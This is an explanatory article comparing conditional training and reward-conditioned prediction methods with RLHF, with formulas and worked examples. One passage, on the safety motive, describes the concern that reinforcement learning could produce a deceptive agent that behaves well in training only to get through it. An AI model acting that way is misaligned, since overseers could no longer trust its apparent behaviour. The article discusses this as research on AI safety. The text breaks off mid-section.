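# Conditional training and reward-conditioned prediction as alternatives to RLHF

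## What was conditional training meant to replace, and why?

Conditional training steers a language model by labelling its training text. A program scores each piece of text, the developer puts a label such as "good" or "bad" in front of it, and the model learns to predict the labelled text as usual. Whoever uses the model later supplies the "good" label, and the model continues from there. The best-known alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model writes its own text, a second model scores it, and the first model is trained to get higher scores. In 2022 and 2023, some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, became interested in conditional training because it uses human preferences without training the model to maximise a score. The companies that build the leading chatbots used RLHF instead.

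### Predicting text, good and bad

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text of $T$ tokens gives the probability of the whole text:

$$\pi_\theta(x)=\pi_\theta(x_1)\cdot\pi_\theta(x_2\mid x_1)\cdots\pi_\theta(x_T\mid x_1,\dots,x_{T-1})$$

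The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first stage, a developer adjusts the weights so that the model assigns as high a probability as possible to a very large body of human-written text, mostly from the web. A model trained only this way is a predictor. It estimates how a text from its training data would continue, and nothing in its training favours answers that are useful to the user.

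In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares how two models respond to the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta, gave George W. Bush's name, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and a 1961 convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped. The first model was working normally, since many web pages ramble like that.

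Pretraining teaches a model to imitate bad text, just as it does rambling text. If three in ten online comments with a certain opening end in an insult, the training loss is lowest when the model gives the insult a 30 percent chance, and a model that gave it 5 percent would have a higher loss. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, list falsehoods, offensive comments, private information and buggy code among the things that models learn to reproduce this way. They also point out that a model given sloppy code will probably continue it with more sloppy code, even if the programmer was hoping for something better.

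Scale does not obviously help here, because a model that predicts text better also predicts insults and bugs better. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) made the general point that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and that making a model bigger does not by itself make it better at the latter.

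Korbak and colleagues considered deleting the bad text but thought this would do too much harm. Earlier work had found that strict filtering badly damages a model's abilities, good data is already scarce, and a narrower range of text can make a model less robust and more socially biased. They concluded that the bad text should stay in, so training needs some other signal to separate it from the rest.

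### How RLHF adds a preference signal

RLHF adds the signal after pretraining. The technique comes from control problems such as Atari games, where people compared clips of a program's behaviour because nobody could write down a formula for what they wanted. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces it from there to text summaries and then to general chat. Most later work followed the example of InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues made from the pretrained model GPT-3 in three steps.

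The researchers first trained GPT-3 on demonstrations, which were good answers that a team of 40 contractors wrote to about 13,000 prompts. This training was still next-token prediction, but on a small, carefully chosen dataset.

The second step produced a reward model. Contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used these rankings to train a network that reads a text and returns a single number. In his doctoral thesis Korbak (2024), *Aligning language models with human preferences*, gives the quantity that such training maximizes, averaged over pairs of texts:

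$$\log\sigma\big(r(x_1)-r(x_2)\big)$$

Here $x_1$ is the text that the person preferred, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If one text scores 2 and the other scores 0, the scores imply about an 88 percent chance that a person prefers the first. This chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so a single score can't be interpreted by itself.

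Optimization came last. The language model wrote answers to some 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO) changed the weights so that high-scoring answers became more likely. Nobody shows the model a correct answer at this stage. It gets only the score of what it wrote. The usual objective, in Korbak's notation, is

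$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta,\pi_0)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the model as it stood when this stage began. The first term is the expected reward, that is, the average score of texts that the model itself writes. The second is the KL penalty. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

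$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every text. It grows as the new model puts more probability on texts that were unlikely under the old one.

Korbak points out that without the penalty, the best model would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. He calls this distribution collapse. It would happen even with a perfect reward model, and nobody wants a chatbot that always gives the same response. In practice, the reward model is also imperfect. Lambert and colleagues describe it as a target for optimization and warn against reading it as an accurate picture of human values. Optimizing too hard for its scores tends to produce texts that score well for the wrong reasons, a problem known as over-optimization.

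The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the starting model. Suppose the starting model replies politely half the time and rudely half the time, and a polite reply scores 1 while a rude one scores 0. With $\beta=1$, the objective is highest when the model is polite 73 percent of the time. With $\beta=0.25$, it is highest at 98 percent, and with $\beta=0$, at 100 percent.

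The method worked well enough to become standard in the industry. In Ouyang and colleagues' comparisons, human raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size about 85 percent of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI then used nearly the same procedure for ChatGPT.

### Who writes the training text

Pretraining is offline, meaning the dataset is fixed before training begins and the model's outputs don't affect it. The optimization step of RLHF is on-policy, meaning the model learns from its own samples. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions, which here is the language model. As the weights change, the samples change too, and the reward model scores the new ones. Lambert notes that people who work on language models use "on-policy" loosely, so it can also cover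 text from a slightly earlier version of the same model.

A fixed dataset may contain thousands of examples of mistakes that the model no longer makes and few of those it still makes. On-policy training uses fresh samples from the model, so it corrects current behaviour. Korbak gives this as the reason RLHF constrains language models so effectively. But on-policy training also lets the model's outputs influence its later training, which is part of what made some safety researchers uneasy.

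### The conditional recipe

Conditional training keeps the fixed dataset and changes what is in it. In the form that Korbak and colleagues used, it goes as follows.

1. **Score the text.** The developer splits each document into sentences, or into lines if it is code, and runs a scoring function over them. The function can be a reward model trained on human judgments or something much simpler, such as a classifier for offensive language.
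2. **Train on labelled text.** Each sentence that scores at or above a chosen threshold gets a control token meaning "good" in front of it, and each of the others gets one meaning "bad". A control token is a special token that states a property of the text after it. The model then learns to predict the whole sequence, labels included.
3. **Request the good label.** At use, the developer places the "good" token at the start and samples what follows.

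If $c^i$ is the label of the $i$-th sentence $x^i$ in a document of $n$ sentences, the quantity to maximize is

$$\log\pi_\theta(c^1,x^1,\dots,c^n,x^n)$$

which is the pretraining objective again, with some extra tokens in the text.

An invented pair of sentences from a thread about a software bug shows the idea:

| Label in front | Sentence |
|---|---|
| good | Thanks for the report, the program crashes when the file is empty. |
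| bad | Only an idiot opens an empty file and then whines that the program crashes. |

Both sentences include the fact that the program crashes on an empty file. A filter would discard the second sentence, including that fact. With conditional training, the model learns from both, but the insult appears only after the "bad" label, so the model should learn to give insults a low probability after the "good" label. How well this works depends on how well the scoring function sorts the text and how cleanly the model learns the difference.

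Conditional training uses the score only to assign each sentence one of two labels, whereas RLHF updates the model's weights to raise the score of what it writes. A sentence that barely clears the threshold gets the same label as one that clears it easily. If the scoring function misjudges some kinds of text, the model will learn a slightly wrong meaning of "good", but no optimizer is searching for texts that exploit the error.

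Before 2023, researchers had already used control tokens to set the style or content of generated text. Korbak and colleagues note that conditional training also resembles the decision transformer, which predicts an agent's actions from a requested reward. Their contribution was to compare several methods, including conditional training, for using preference scores during pretraining, which they called pretraining with human feedback (PHF). Developers can also use conditional training later, to fine-tune a pretrained model.

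### Why avoid optimizing reward?

Part of the motive was practical. Korbak and colleagues observe that large models are quite resistant to forgetting their training data. A developer who lets a model learn to imitate bad text and then tries to train the habit away may therefore be creating extra work. It seemed better to mark the bad text from the start.

The other motive concerned the kind of system that training produces. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) proposes treating a pretrained language model as a predictive model of the world whose only evidence is the text in its training data. A prompt then works as a condition, and the model predicts what text would come next if the prompt's text existed. For example, a user could give the model the record of a researcher starting a project and ask for the record of the outcome a year later. Hubinger and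 colleagues thought this was the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from such models, as long as the user takes care that the model is predicting text by, say, a careful human rather than a malicious AI.

All of this assumes that the model is a predictor, and reinforcement learning might change that. The fear was that training for reward would turn the predictor into an agent, a system that chooses its outputs to serve some goal of its own. In the worst case the agent would be deceptive, behaving well during training only to get through it. Hubinger and colleagues stress how hard it is to tell from the outside which of the two RLHF has produced, since a model that predicts helpful answers and an agent that gives them for the sake of reward could respond identically to every test prompt. The difference matters because a developer can pick a safer condition for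 a predictor, but changing the condition gives no assurance with an agent, which may go on pursuing its goal under the new one.

The *RLHF conditioning hypothesis* is the hopeful possibility that a model after RLHF can be accurately described as a predictor that applies a particular condition to what it learned in pretraining, and that RLHF has not made it an agent. On this view, a chatbot after RLHF is still predicting text, under an unwritten condition such as "what follows is a helpful reply". The researchers who named the hypothesis considered it plausible but uncertain.

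Conditional training seemed attractive because it might make the question less pressing. The developer writes the condition as a label, and the model is trained only to predict. Researchers disagree about how far one can rely on that.

Korbak and colleagues meant conditional training to replace plain imitation during pretraining, along with the practice of leaving human preferences to the fine-tuning stage. In his thesis, Korbak describes the techniques as different from RLHF and complementary to it. Dropping reinforcement learning altogether was a more ambitious idea, and its appeal came from the safety argument.

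Explaining what became of conditional training requires knowing how models trained on labelled text compared with RLHF models, both in the quality of their writing and in how often they misbehaved. It also requires knowing why the developers of the leading models still chose reinforcement learning and kept choosing it. Lambert reports in the 2026 edition of his book that reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of the computing power used to train those models.

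## How does predicting actions from a requested reward work, and when does it fail?

By 2019, reinforcement learning researchers were asking predictors for actions that would lead to high rewards, and they have since worked out fairly precisely when this works. In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that chooses actions in an environment, such as a game or a simulated robot. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment, acts, and receives a number as its reward. An episode is a run from start to finish, and the return is the total reward collected over an episode, or from a given step to its end.

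Reward-conditioned prediction gives the model the return as an input. The model learns from recorded episodes to predict the action the agent took, given the state and the return that followed. To use the model, someone enters a high return, and the agent takes the action the model predicts. Conventional methods instead estimate the return that will follow from a state or an action, or adjust the agent directly so that actions with high returns become more likely, and many do both.

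### Upside-down reinforcement learning

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, named the approach for how it moves the reward from the model's output to its input. The agent receives a command with two numbers, a desired return and the number of steps available to earn it, called the horizon.

An untrained agent has no examples of earning a high reward, so Schmidhuber relabeled past episodes with what they achieved. Suppose the agent was told to earn 100 points in 50 steps and earned 30. The episode is still a correct example of earning 30 points in 50 steps, so it goes into the training data under that command. Any stretch within an episode can be relabeled the same way, and by Schmidhuber's count a single run of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million training examples.

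Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, turned the proposal into working agents. Their procedure is a loop.

1. The agent acts at random for a few episodes, and the program stores them.
2. The model trains on the stored episodes by ordinary supervised learning. Its input is a state, the return that the agent went on to earn from there, and the number of steps this took. Its target is the action that the agent chose.
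3. The program picks commands a little more ambitious than the agent's best results so far. It takes the stored episodes with the highest returns and sets the horizon to their average length. It draws the desired return at random from between their average return and one standard deviation above it.
4. The agent acts under the new commands. After each step the program subtracts the reward just earned from the desired return and takes one step off the horizon. It stores the new episodes, keeps only the best, and goes back to step 2.

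The model in step 2 approximates a conditional probability:

$$B(a\mid s,g,h)=P(\text{action }a\mid\text{state }s\text{ and a return of }g\text{ within }h\text{ steps})$$

This is the probability that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, given that it earned the return $g$ over the next $h$ steps. In a very small environment one can find it by counting. Srivastava and colleagues give an example with four states. From state $s_0$, action $a_1$ pays 2 and leads to $s_1$, where the only action, $a_3$, costs 1. Action $a_2$ pays 1 and ends the episode. The complete model is a table:

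| Command | State | Action |
|---|---|---|
| earn 2 in one step | $s_0$ | $a_1$ |
| earn 1 in one step | $s_0$ | $a_2$ |
| earn 1 in two steps | $s_0$ | $a_1$ |
| lose 1 in one step | $s_1$ | $a_3$ |

The supervised training does not favour high returns, so the table works as well for choosing actions that lose a point as for choosing actions that win two. The agent improves because the program raises the requested return and discards the worse episodes.

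Srivastava and colleagues compared upside-down RL with standard algorithms on four benchmark tasks, with 20 runs of each. On a lunar landing task, every algorithm succeeded, and upside-down RL did about as well as DQN and worse than A2C. It clearly beat both on a task of dodging fireballs in a video game. On a simulated swimmer, it matched DDPG and beat both TRPO and PPO, the algorithm OpenAI later used for InstructGPT. It did badly at balancing a double pendulum, where it learned much more slowly than the others and some runs never solved the task in the time allowed. When the researchers withheld all reward until the last step of each episode, the conventional algorithms became unstable, very slow or useless, while upside-down RL kept much of its performance.

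Ordinary networks that received the command alongside the state gave very inconsistent results, so the researchers chose designs in which the command directly scales other signals in the network, to ensure that it would affect the output. With these designs, the return that a lunar landing agent earned had a correlation of about 0.98 with the return they requested.

Kumar, Peng and Levine independently developed nearly the same method in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019). They also tried conditioning on advantage, which is how much better an action is than the average for its state. Robotics researchers returned to that variant several years later.

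### The decision transformer

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, brought the method close to language modelling. They used the GPT architecture and worked offline, from recorded episodes. The model reads each episode as a sequence:

$$G_1,\;s_1,\;a_1,\;\;G_2,\;s_2,\;a_2,\;\;\dots\qquad\text{with}\quad G_t=r_t+r_{t+1}+\cdots+r_T$$

Here $s_t$, $a_t$ and $r_t$ are the state, action and reward at step $t$ of an episode with $T$ steps, and $G_t$ is the return-to-go, the total reward from step $t$ onward. If the rewards in an episode are 0, 3 and 2, the returns-to-go are 5, 5 and 2. The model learns to predict each action from the recent returns-to-go, states and actions. To use the model, the operator enters a target return and the starting state, and the program subtracts each reward from the target as the agent receives it. This is close to conditional training, but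 the model is given a number instead of "good" or "bad", and the number is updated at every step.

The main baseline was conservative Q-learning (CQL), a conventional offline method that makes deliberately pessimistic value estimates. On Atari games, both methods learned from 1 percent of another agent's recorded play. A score of 0 matches that of random play, and 100 matches that of a professional gamer.

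| Game | Decision transformer | CQL | Plain imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 |

Chen and colleagues describe the decision transformer as competitive with CQL in three of the four games. It did far worse than CQL at Qbert, and its Breakout score varied widely across its three runs.

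They also used 12 datasets of simulated robot movement, nine of them from a benchmark called D4RL. The decision transformer beat CQL on seven of the 12 and lost on five. On the D4RL datasets it averaged 74.7 against CQL's 63.9, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. Its largest win among those nine was on mixed-quality recordings of a walking robot (66.6 against 26.7), and its largest loss was on similar recordings of a running robot (36.6 against 46.2).

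A simpler method did about as well on some of this data. Chen and colleagues trained a model to imitate only the 10 percent of the data with the highest returns. It averaged 56.7 over eight of the robot datasets, against 56.1 for the decision transformer. On Atari, where data were scarce, it did much worse, scoring 28.5 at Breakout against the decision transformer's 267.5. So learning from the bad episodes helped when there were too few good ones. Korbak and colleagues relied on much the same reasoning when they kept bad text in the pretraining data.

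The method again handled delayed reward well. When the researchers gave the whole reward at the end of the episode on one hopping task, CQL's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while the decision transformer's fell only from 107.6 to 107.3. This matters for language models because a chatbot's reply usually gets one score after its last token.

### The trouble with luck

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 5. The gamble gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 1. Both actions appear equally often in the training data.

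A dataset of 1,000 episodes contains 500 safe choices and 500 gambles, and about 50 of the gambles paid 10. Every episode with a return of 10 was a gamble. A model that has learned the data perfectly will therefore gamble whenever someone requests 10, and it will earn 1 on average. When someone requests 5, it takes the safe action and earns 5. More data of the same kind would not help, because the model already predicts correctly.

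The reason is visible in the formula for the policy that return conditioning learns, which Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive from Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(a\mid s,g)=\beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g\mid s,a)}{P_\beta(g\mid s)}$$

Here $g$ is the requested return and $\beta$ is the behaviour policy, which produced the data. For the gamble and a request of 10, the formula gives $0.5\times 0.1/0.05=1$. The model predicts what the agent probably did, given that it earned 10, but someone choosing an action needs to know what the agent would probably earn by taking it. These two questions have different answers whenever the outcome depends partly on chance.

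Requests for "at least this much" reward work a little differently, and are more like the "good" label that Korbak and colleagues put on sentences scoring above a threshold.

| Request | Chance of gambling | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| exactly 5 | 0% | 5.00 |
| at least 5 | 9% | 4.64 |
| at least 6 | 100% | 1.00 |

A modest threshold does nearly as well as the best possible request, and a slightly higher one is disastrous.

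Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) showed the effect in trained models in *You Can't Count on Luck*. In their gambling task, a safe action always gives a reward of 1. A decision transformer averaged −0.02 at its best setting, while CQL earned the full 1.0. On the number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random, the decision transformer scored 0.57 against CQL's 0.70. It beat CQL at Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, 0.80 to 0.61, so the method does not always fail when outcomes depend on luck. They point out that the usual benchmarks, including Atari and most simulated robot tasks, are deterministic or nearly so, which had hidden the problem.

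They also prove that an agent can reliably achieve a requested outcome exactly when conditioning on that outcome leaves the environment's own probabilities unchanged. A return of 10 doesn't meet this condition, because the gamble succeeded in every episode that earned 10 but succeeds only one time in ten in the real environment.

The proposed remedy, ESPER, changes the label. One network sorts the episodes into clusters, and training penalizes this network if the clusters help a second network predict how random events turned out. Each episode is then labeled with the average return of its cluster, and the rest of the training is as before. In the example above, the clusters would be "gambled" and "played safe", with labels 1 and 5. ESPER scored 1.0 on the gambling task, 0.81 at 2048 and 0.99 at Connect Four, ahead of the decision transformer on all three.

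Schmidhuber anticipated part of this problem and suggested putting the expected reward into the command when the environment is random. He noted that if chance also affects the next state, computing that expectation requires dynamic programming, the conventional technique of calculating the values of earlier states from those of later ones. The fix therefore brings back some of the methods that upside-down RL was supposed to avoid.

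### When the request is nearly optimal

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give three conditions under which a model with unlimited data will earn roughly what the operator requests.

- The requested return occurs in the data. From every starting state, the behaviour policy earns it with probability at least $\alpha$.
- The environment is nearly deterministic. At each step, the chance that the reward or the next state differs from its usual value is at most $\epsilon$.
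- The request stays consistent, falling by exactly the reward that the agent has earned so far.

If these hold, and each step pays at most 1, then over an episode of $H$ steps

$$\text{requested return}-\text{average return earned}\;\le\;\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2$$

With no randomness, the right-hand side is zero, so requesting the best achievable return produces it. A little randomness quickly weakens the guarantee. If an episode has 10 steps, one episode in ten achieves the requested return, and each step has a 1 percent chance of surprise, the bound is 12. That is uninformative because the maximum return is 10. With a 0.01 percent chance of surprise, the bound is 0.12. These are worst cases, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that the loss is about that large in some problems.

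The operator also has to know what reward to request, and sometimes no request produces the best behavior. Suppose a good action yields a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, a bad one does so with probability 0.1, and the people who produced the data chose the good action only a tenth of the time. Rewards of 1 in the data then came equally often from each action, so a model asked for a reward of 1 chooses each half the time and averages 0.5. That is better than the data's average of 0.18 but worse than the 0.9 from always taking the good action, because the model's choices still depend on how often people chose each action.

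High returns can also be too rare to learn from, even in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a problem in which the episodes that reveal the better first action are so rare that the model needs about $10^{H/2}$ episodes in total, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode. For 20 steps, that is ten billion episodes. In a simpler test, they rewarded a simulated particle for reaching a target and penalized it for crossing a ring around the target. The training data came from particles moving at random, which usually spent longer in the ring than on the target if they entered at all. Hardly any episode had a positive return, and neither of the return-conditioned methods they tried learned to earn one.

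### Why good parts of different episodes stay apart

Suppose some episodes begin in room A. The agent walks into a corridor in half of them, always turns the wrong way there, and earns nothing. Other episodes begin in room B, lead into the same corridor, and always end with the correct turn and a reward of 1. Together, the episodes show that an agent starting in room A can succeed by walking into the corridor and making the correct turn.

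A method based on dynamic programming finds this route. It learns from the room B episodes that the corridor is worth 1, and then that walking from room A into the corridor is also worth 1. Return conditioning labels whole episodes, and no episode that began in room A earned 1, so the data don't show how to fulfil a request for 1 from there. A request for 0 only reproduces the old behaviour. Researchers call the ability to combine parts of different episodes stitching. This example, adapted from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, shows that return conditioning lacks this ability even with unlimited data.

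A neural network might still generalize from one kind of episode to the other, so the researchers tested this with the simulated particle and a wall. On an easy dataset, a simple return-conditioned network did almost as well as dynamic programming. The decision transformer failed completely because it conditions on the whole history, and every history in the data that began at the test's starting point continued to the wrong place. When the researchers added distracting episodes that began at the same point and led away from the target, the simple network failed too. It had apparently been following the most common behaviour until it reached a place where the return helped predict the action.

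Dynamic programming also outperformed return conditioning on most of the D4RL datasets that Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried, most clearly on mazes that require stitching. Return conditioning had an advantage on a pen-turning task with only 25 good human demonstrations, but lost it when 5,000 expert episodes were available. These results are less favorable to return conditioning than those of Chen and colleagues, partly because they come from harder mazes and comparisons with newer methods. The standard objection is still that return conditioning struggles with stitching. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this "the central limitation" in its chapter on decision transformers, then covers variants designed to address it.

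### Repeating the loop

A model can also collect new episodes and learn from them, as upside-down RL did from the start. *Online Decision Transformer* (2022) applies this to a decision transformer that has already been trained offline. The operator requests a very high return to encourage exploration. In one experiment, the request was 7,200 during exploration and 3,600 in the final evaluation. The program then replaces the requested return with the one the model earned and adds the episode to the training data. Without this relabelling, performance soon levelled off well below the best result.

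Relabelling causes a separate problem when outcomes are partly random. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) prove in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* that repeating the relabelling loop need not lead to the best policy and can make a good one worse. Their example has two goals and two actions, and each action reaches its own goal 60 percent of the time and the other goal 40 percent.

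The best policy always takes the action that matches the goal, and it succeeds 60 percent of the time. If the two goals are requested equally often, it takes each action half the time. Every episode is then relabeled with the goal it reached. Of the episodes that reached the first goal, 60 percent used the matching action and 40 percent used the other one. The next model copies those proportions, so it takes the matching action only 60 percent of the time and succeeds 52 percent of the time. Further rounds of relabeling and training don't change that success rate.

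How much this matters depends on how random the environment is. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) proves that the learned policies and their values change continuously as the environment becomes less deterministic. A very small amount of randomness should therefore have little effect.

Some researchers have gone back to conventional reinforcement learning for the online stage. *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (2026) keeps the requested return as an input but drops the relabelling. Its reinforcement learning algorithms compare an action's probability under the new and old models. If the old model acted under a request for 7,200 but relabelling changes the recorded request to 2,000, the comparison uses the wrong probabilities. Removing the relabelling made training much more stable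 and improved the results.

### Mistaking an action for evidence

Predicting actions can fail even when nobody requests a return. For example, a model might be trained to imitate recordings of experts who know which of two doors hides a prize, though the recordings don't show how they know. The model doesn't have the experts' information, so it goes left half the time. Once it has started toward the left door, it predicts that the prize must be there, because every expert who went left in the recordings was right.

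*Shaking the foundations* (2021), by Ortega and colleagues, calls this a delusion, in which the agent mistakes its own action for evidence about the task. It happens when a hidden factor, here the expert's knowledge, influenced both the actions and the outcomes in the data. Treating the model's own actions as interventions, meaning choices that reveal nothing about facts already settled, fixes the problem. The model then learns about the task only from what happens after it acts. This requires a model of cause and effect, or training data in which a teacher shows what the expert would have done in the situations the learner meets. The problem does not arise without a hidden factor, and the researchers think many practical domains may suffer little from it.

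### Advantage labels for robots

In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence described RECAP, a version of the method that deals with some of these failures. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, used it to train a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements.

The robot attempts a task, and the team labels each attempt as a success or a failure. People sometimes take over the controls to show how to correct a mistake. A separate network, the value function, learns to judge from the images how far the robot is from finishing successfully. For each action, the program then computes the advantage, comparing what followed with what the value function expected beforehand:

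$$A(o_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1}r_{t'}+V(o_{t+N})\right]-V(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$ and $V$ is the value function's estimate. Actions whose advantage is high enough get a positive label, and the robot model trains on all the data, including the labels, by supervised learning. When the robot is in use, the operator supplies the positive label. This is very close to conditional training, except that the threshold applies to an action's advantage instead of a raw score.

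After the first $N$ steps, an estimate of the average outcome replaces the actual one, so the label no longer depends on luck later in the episode. An action in a failed attempt can also get a positive label if it led to a position from which other attempts succeeded, which allows limited stitching. However, the value function estimates the average outcome of past behaviour, not the best the robot could do from each position. Amin and colleagues accept that more ambitious estimators would be better in principle, but say they chose this one because it is simple and reliable.

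Luck within the first $N$ steps can still distort the labels. In the earlier example, the average payoff in the data is 3, so relative to that average a safe choice scores +2, an unlucky gamble −3 and a lucky gamble +7. If the program labels each choice by its own result, lucky gambles get the positive label too. They are rare enough that the model, when given the positive label, chooses the safe action 91 percent of the time, and a second round on fresh data raises this to 99 percent. Classifier-free guidance can also strengthen the model's preference without another round, by comparing its predictions with and without the label and exaggerating the difference.

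Amin and colleagues chose labels over ordinary reinforcement learning for practical reasons. Their model generates movements by gradually refining random noise, and the probability of an action, which policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO normally need, is not easy to compute. Another family of methods gives good actions more weight in training, but Amin and colleagues objected that this effectively throws away much of the data. In their own comparison, advantage labels did significantly better than a policy-gradient method. On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of completed tasks per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

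Those results come from the company that built the system, and outside checks are limited. *RePO-VLA* (2026) compares RECAP's labelling step with a rival method that trains on deliberately induced mistakes and their corrections, using equal amounts of data for each. The official code was not available, so the researchers used another group's reproduction. They concluded that neither method was consistently better.

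Other groups have adopted the technique anyway. *SOP* (2026) runs it continuously, sending new weights to its robots every 25 training steps. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) uses it as the offline baseline in a study with 96 robots, and marks actions with special positive and negative tokens, much like the control tokens of language models. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) adds the words "Advantage: positive" to the written instruction. *WCM* (2026) uses RECAP for one of its models on a real robot arm because on-policy practice is slow and can damage the hardware. However, a review, *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), finds that policy gradients such as PPO are still the most common choice when vision-language-action models learn online.

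### Which failures carry over to text

A language model that writes a single reply is an unusually favourable case because, once the prompt is given, the tokens it chooses fully determine the reward. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. Each chosen token is simply added to the text, and a fixed reward model always gives the same text the same score. The prompt itself may be random, because the guarantee of Brandfonbrener and colleagues allows for random starting states. The reward model can still score a text wrongly, but it makes the same error every time, so the error adds no randomness.

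Luck becomes a problem again when each label is one person's rating. Suppose, with the same numbers as in the gambling example, that raters always give a plain answer 5 out of 10, while one rater in ten gives a risky joke 10 and the rest give it 0. A model asked for a 10 will tell the joke. Averaging several ratings of each text reduces the problem, as does training a reward model on many judgments and using its scores as the labels.

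Conversations are harder for this method because the model doesn't control the user's replies. Paster and colleagues list conversation among the everyday tasks in which chance matters. A support assistant might guess the cause of a fault without asking any questions and sometimes be right. If the developer labels whole conversations by whether the customer left satisfied, these lucky guesses enter the training data as examples of good support. Tools add more chance, since a faulty program that passes an unreliable test on the third attempt gets the same label as one that works.

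Stitching matters for the same long tasks. One transcript may contain an excellent diagnosis and a botched repair, while another contains a poor diagnosis and a good repair. A label on the whole transcript marks both as failures. Labelling each sentence separately, as Korbak and colleagues did, avoids this but does not show whether an early sentence helped later on. A large pretrained model may well combine the good parts anyway because it has seen so much other text. The experiments on stitching used small networks in simple simulations, so they don't show whether large models can do this.

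Delusions can affect even a single reply. People often write from knowledge that is not in the text. A model that imitates an engineer's report may state that the disk was full, without having seen any logs, and then write the rest of the report as though someone had checked. Conditioning on a "good" label does not prevent this if the scorer cannot check the claim either.

For single replies with a fixed scorer, the condition most likely to fail is that the data contain good examples. If almost none of the recorded answers to a difficult question are correct, producing a correct one on request requires the model to go beyond its training data. Chen and colleagues found some tasks, such as the Atari game Seaquest, where a decision transformer earned more reward than the best episode in its training data when they requested it, but the theory doesn't guarantee this.

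## How does conditioning on a high reward differ mathematically from RLHF?

When a fixed reward model scores a single reply, the score is deterministic, so we can write down exactly what a perfectly trained reward-conditioned model would do, as we can for RLHF. Both methods start from a base distribution over texts and make high-scoring texts more likely, but they differ in how much they raise those probabilities. This difference matters most when the reward model is wrong.

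### The optimum of the RLHF objective

The RLHF objective $J$ is the average reward minus the KL penalty, which has weight $\beta$. To find the model $\pi$ that maximizes it, take the starting model $\pi_0$, multiply the probability of each text by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities again sum to 1:

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_x\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

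Taking logarithms gives $r(x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_0(x)}+\beta\log Z$. Putting this into the objective turns it into

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every model. The divergence in the second term is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, built their account of RLHF on this result, which predates their paper. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that it was already known in work on control as inference, which treats choosing actions as a probability problem.

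Under this formula, each extra point of reward multiplies a text's odds relative to another text by $e^{1/\beta}$. This factor is 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and 55 at $\beta=0.25$, which gives the 73 and 98 percent in the earlier example of polite and rude replies.

### Bayes' rule for a label

A perfectly trained conditional model follows Bayes' rule:

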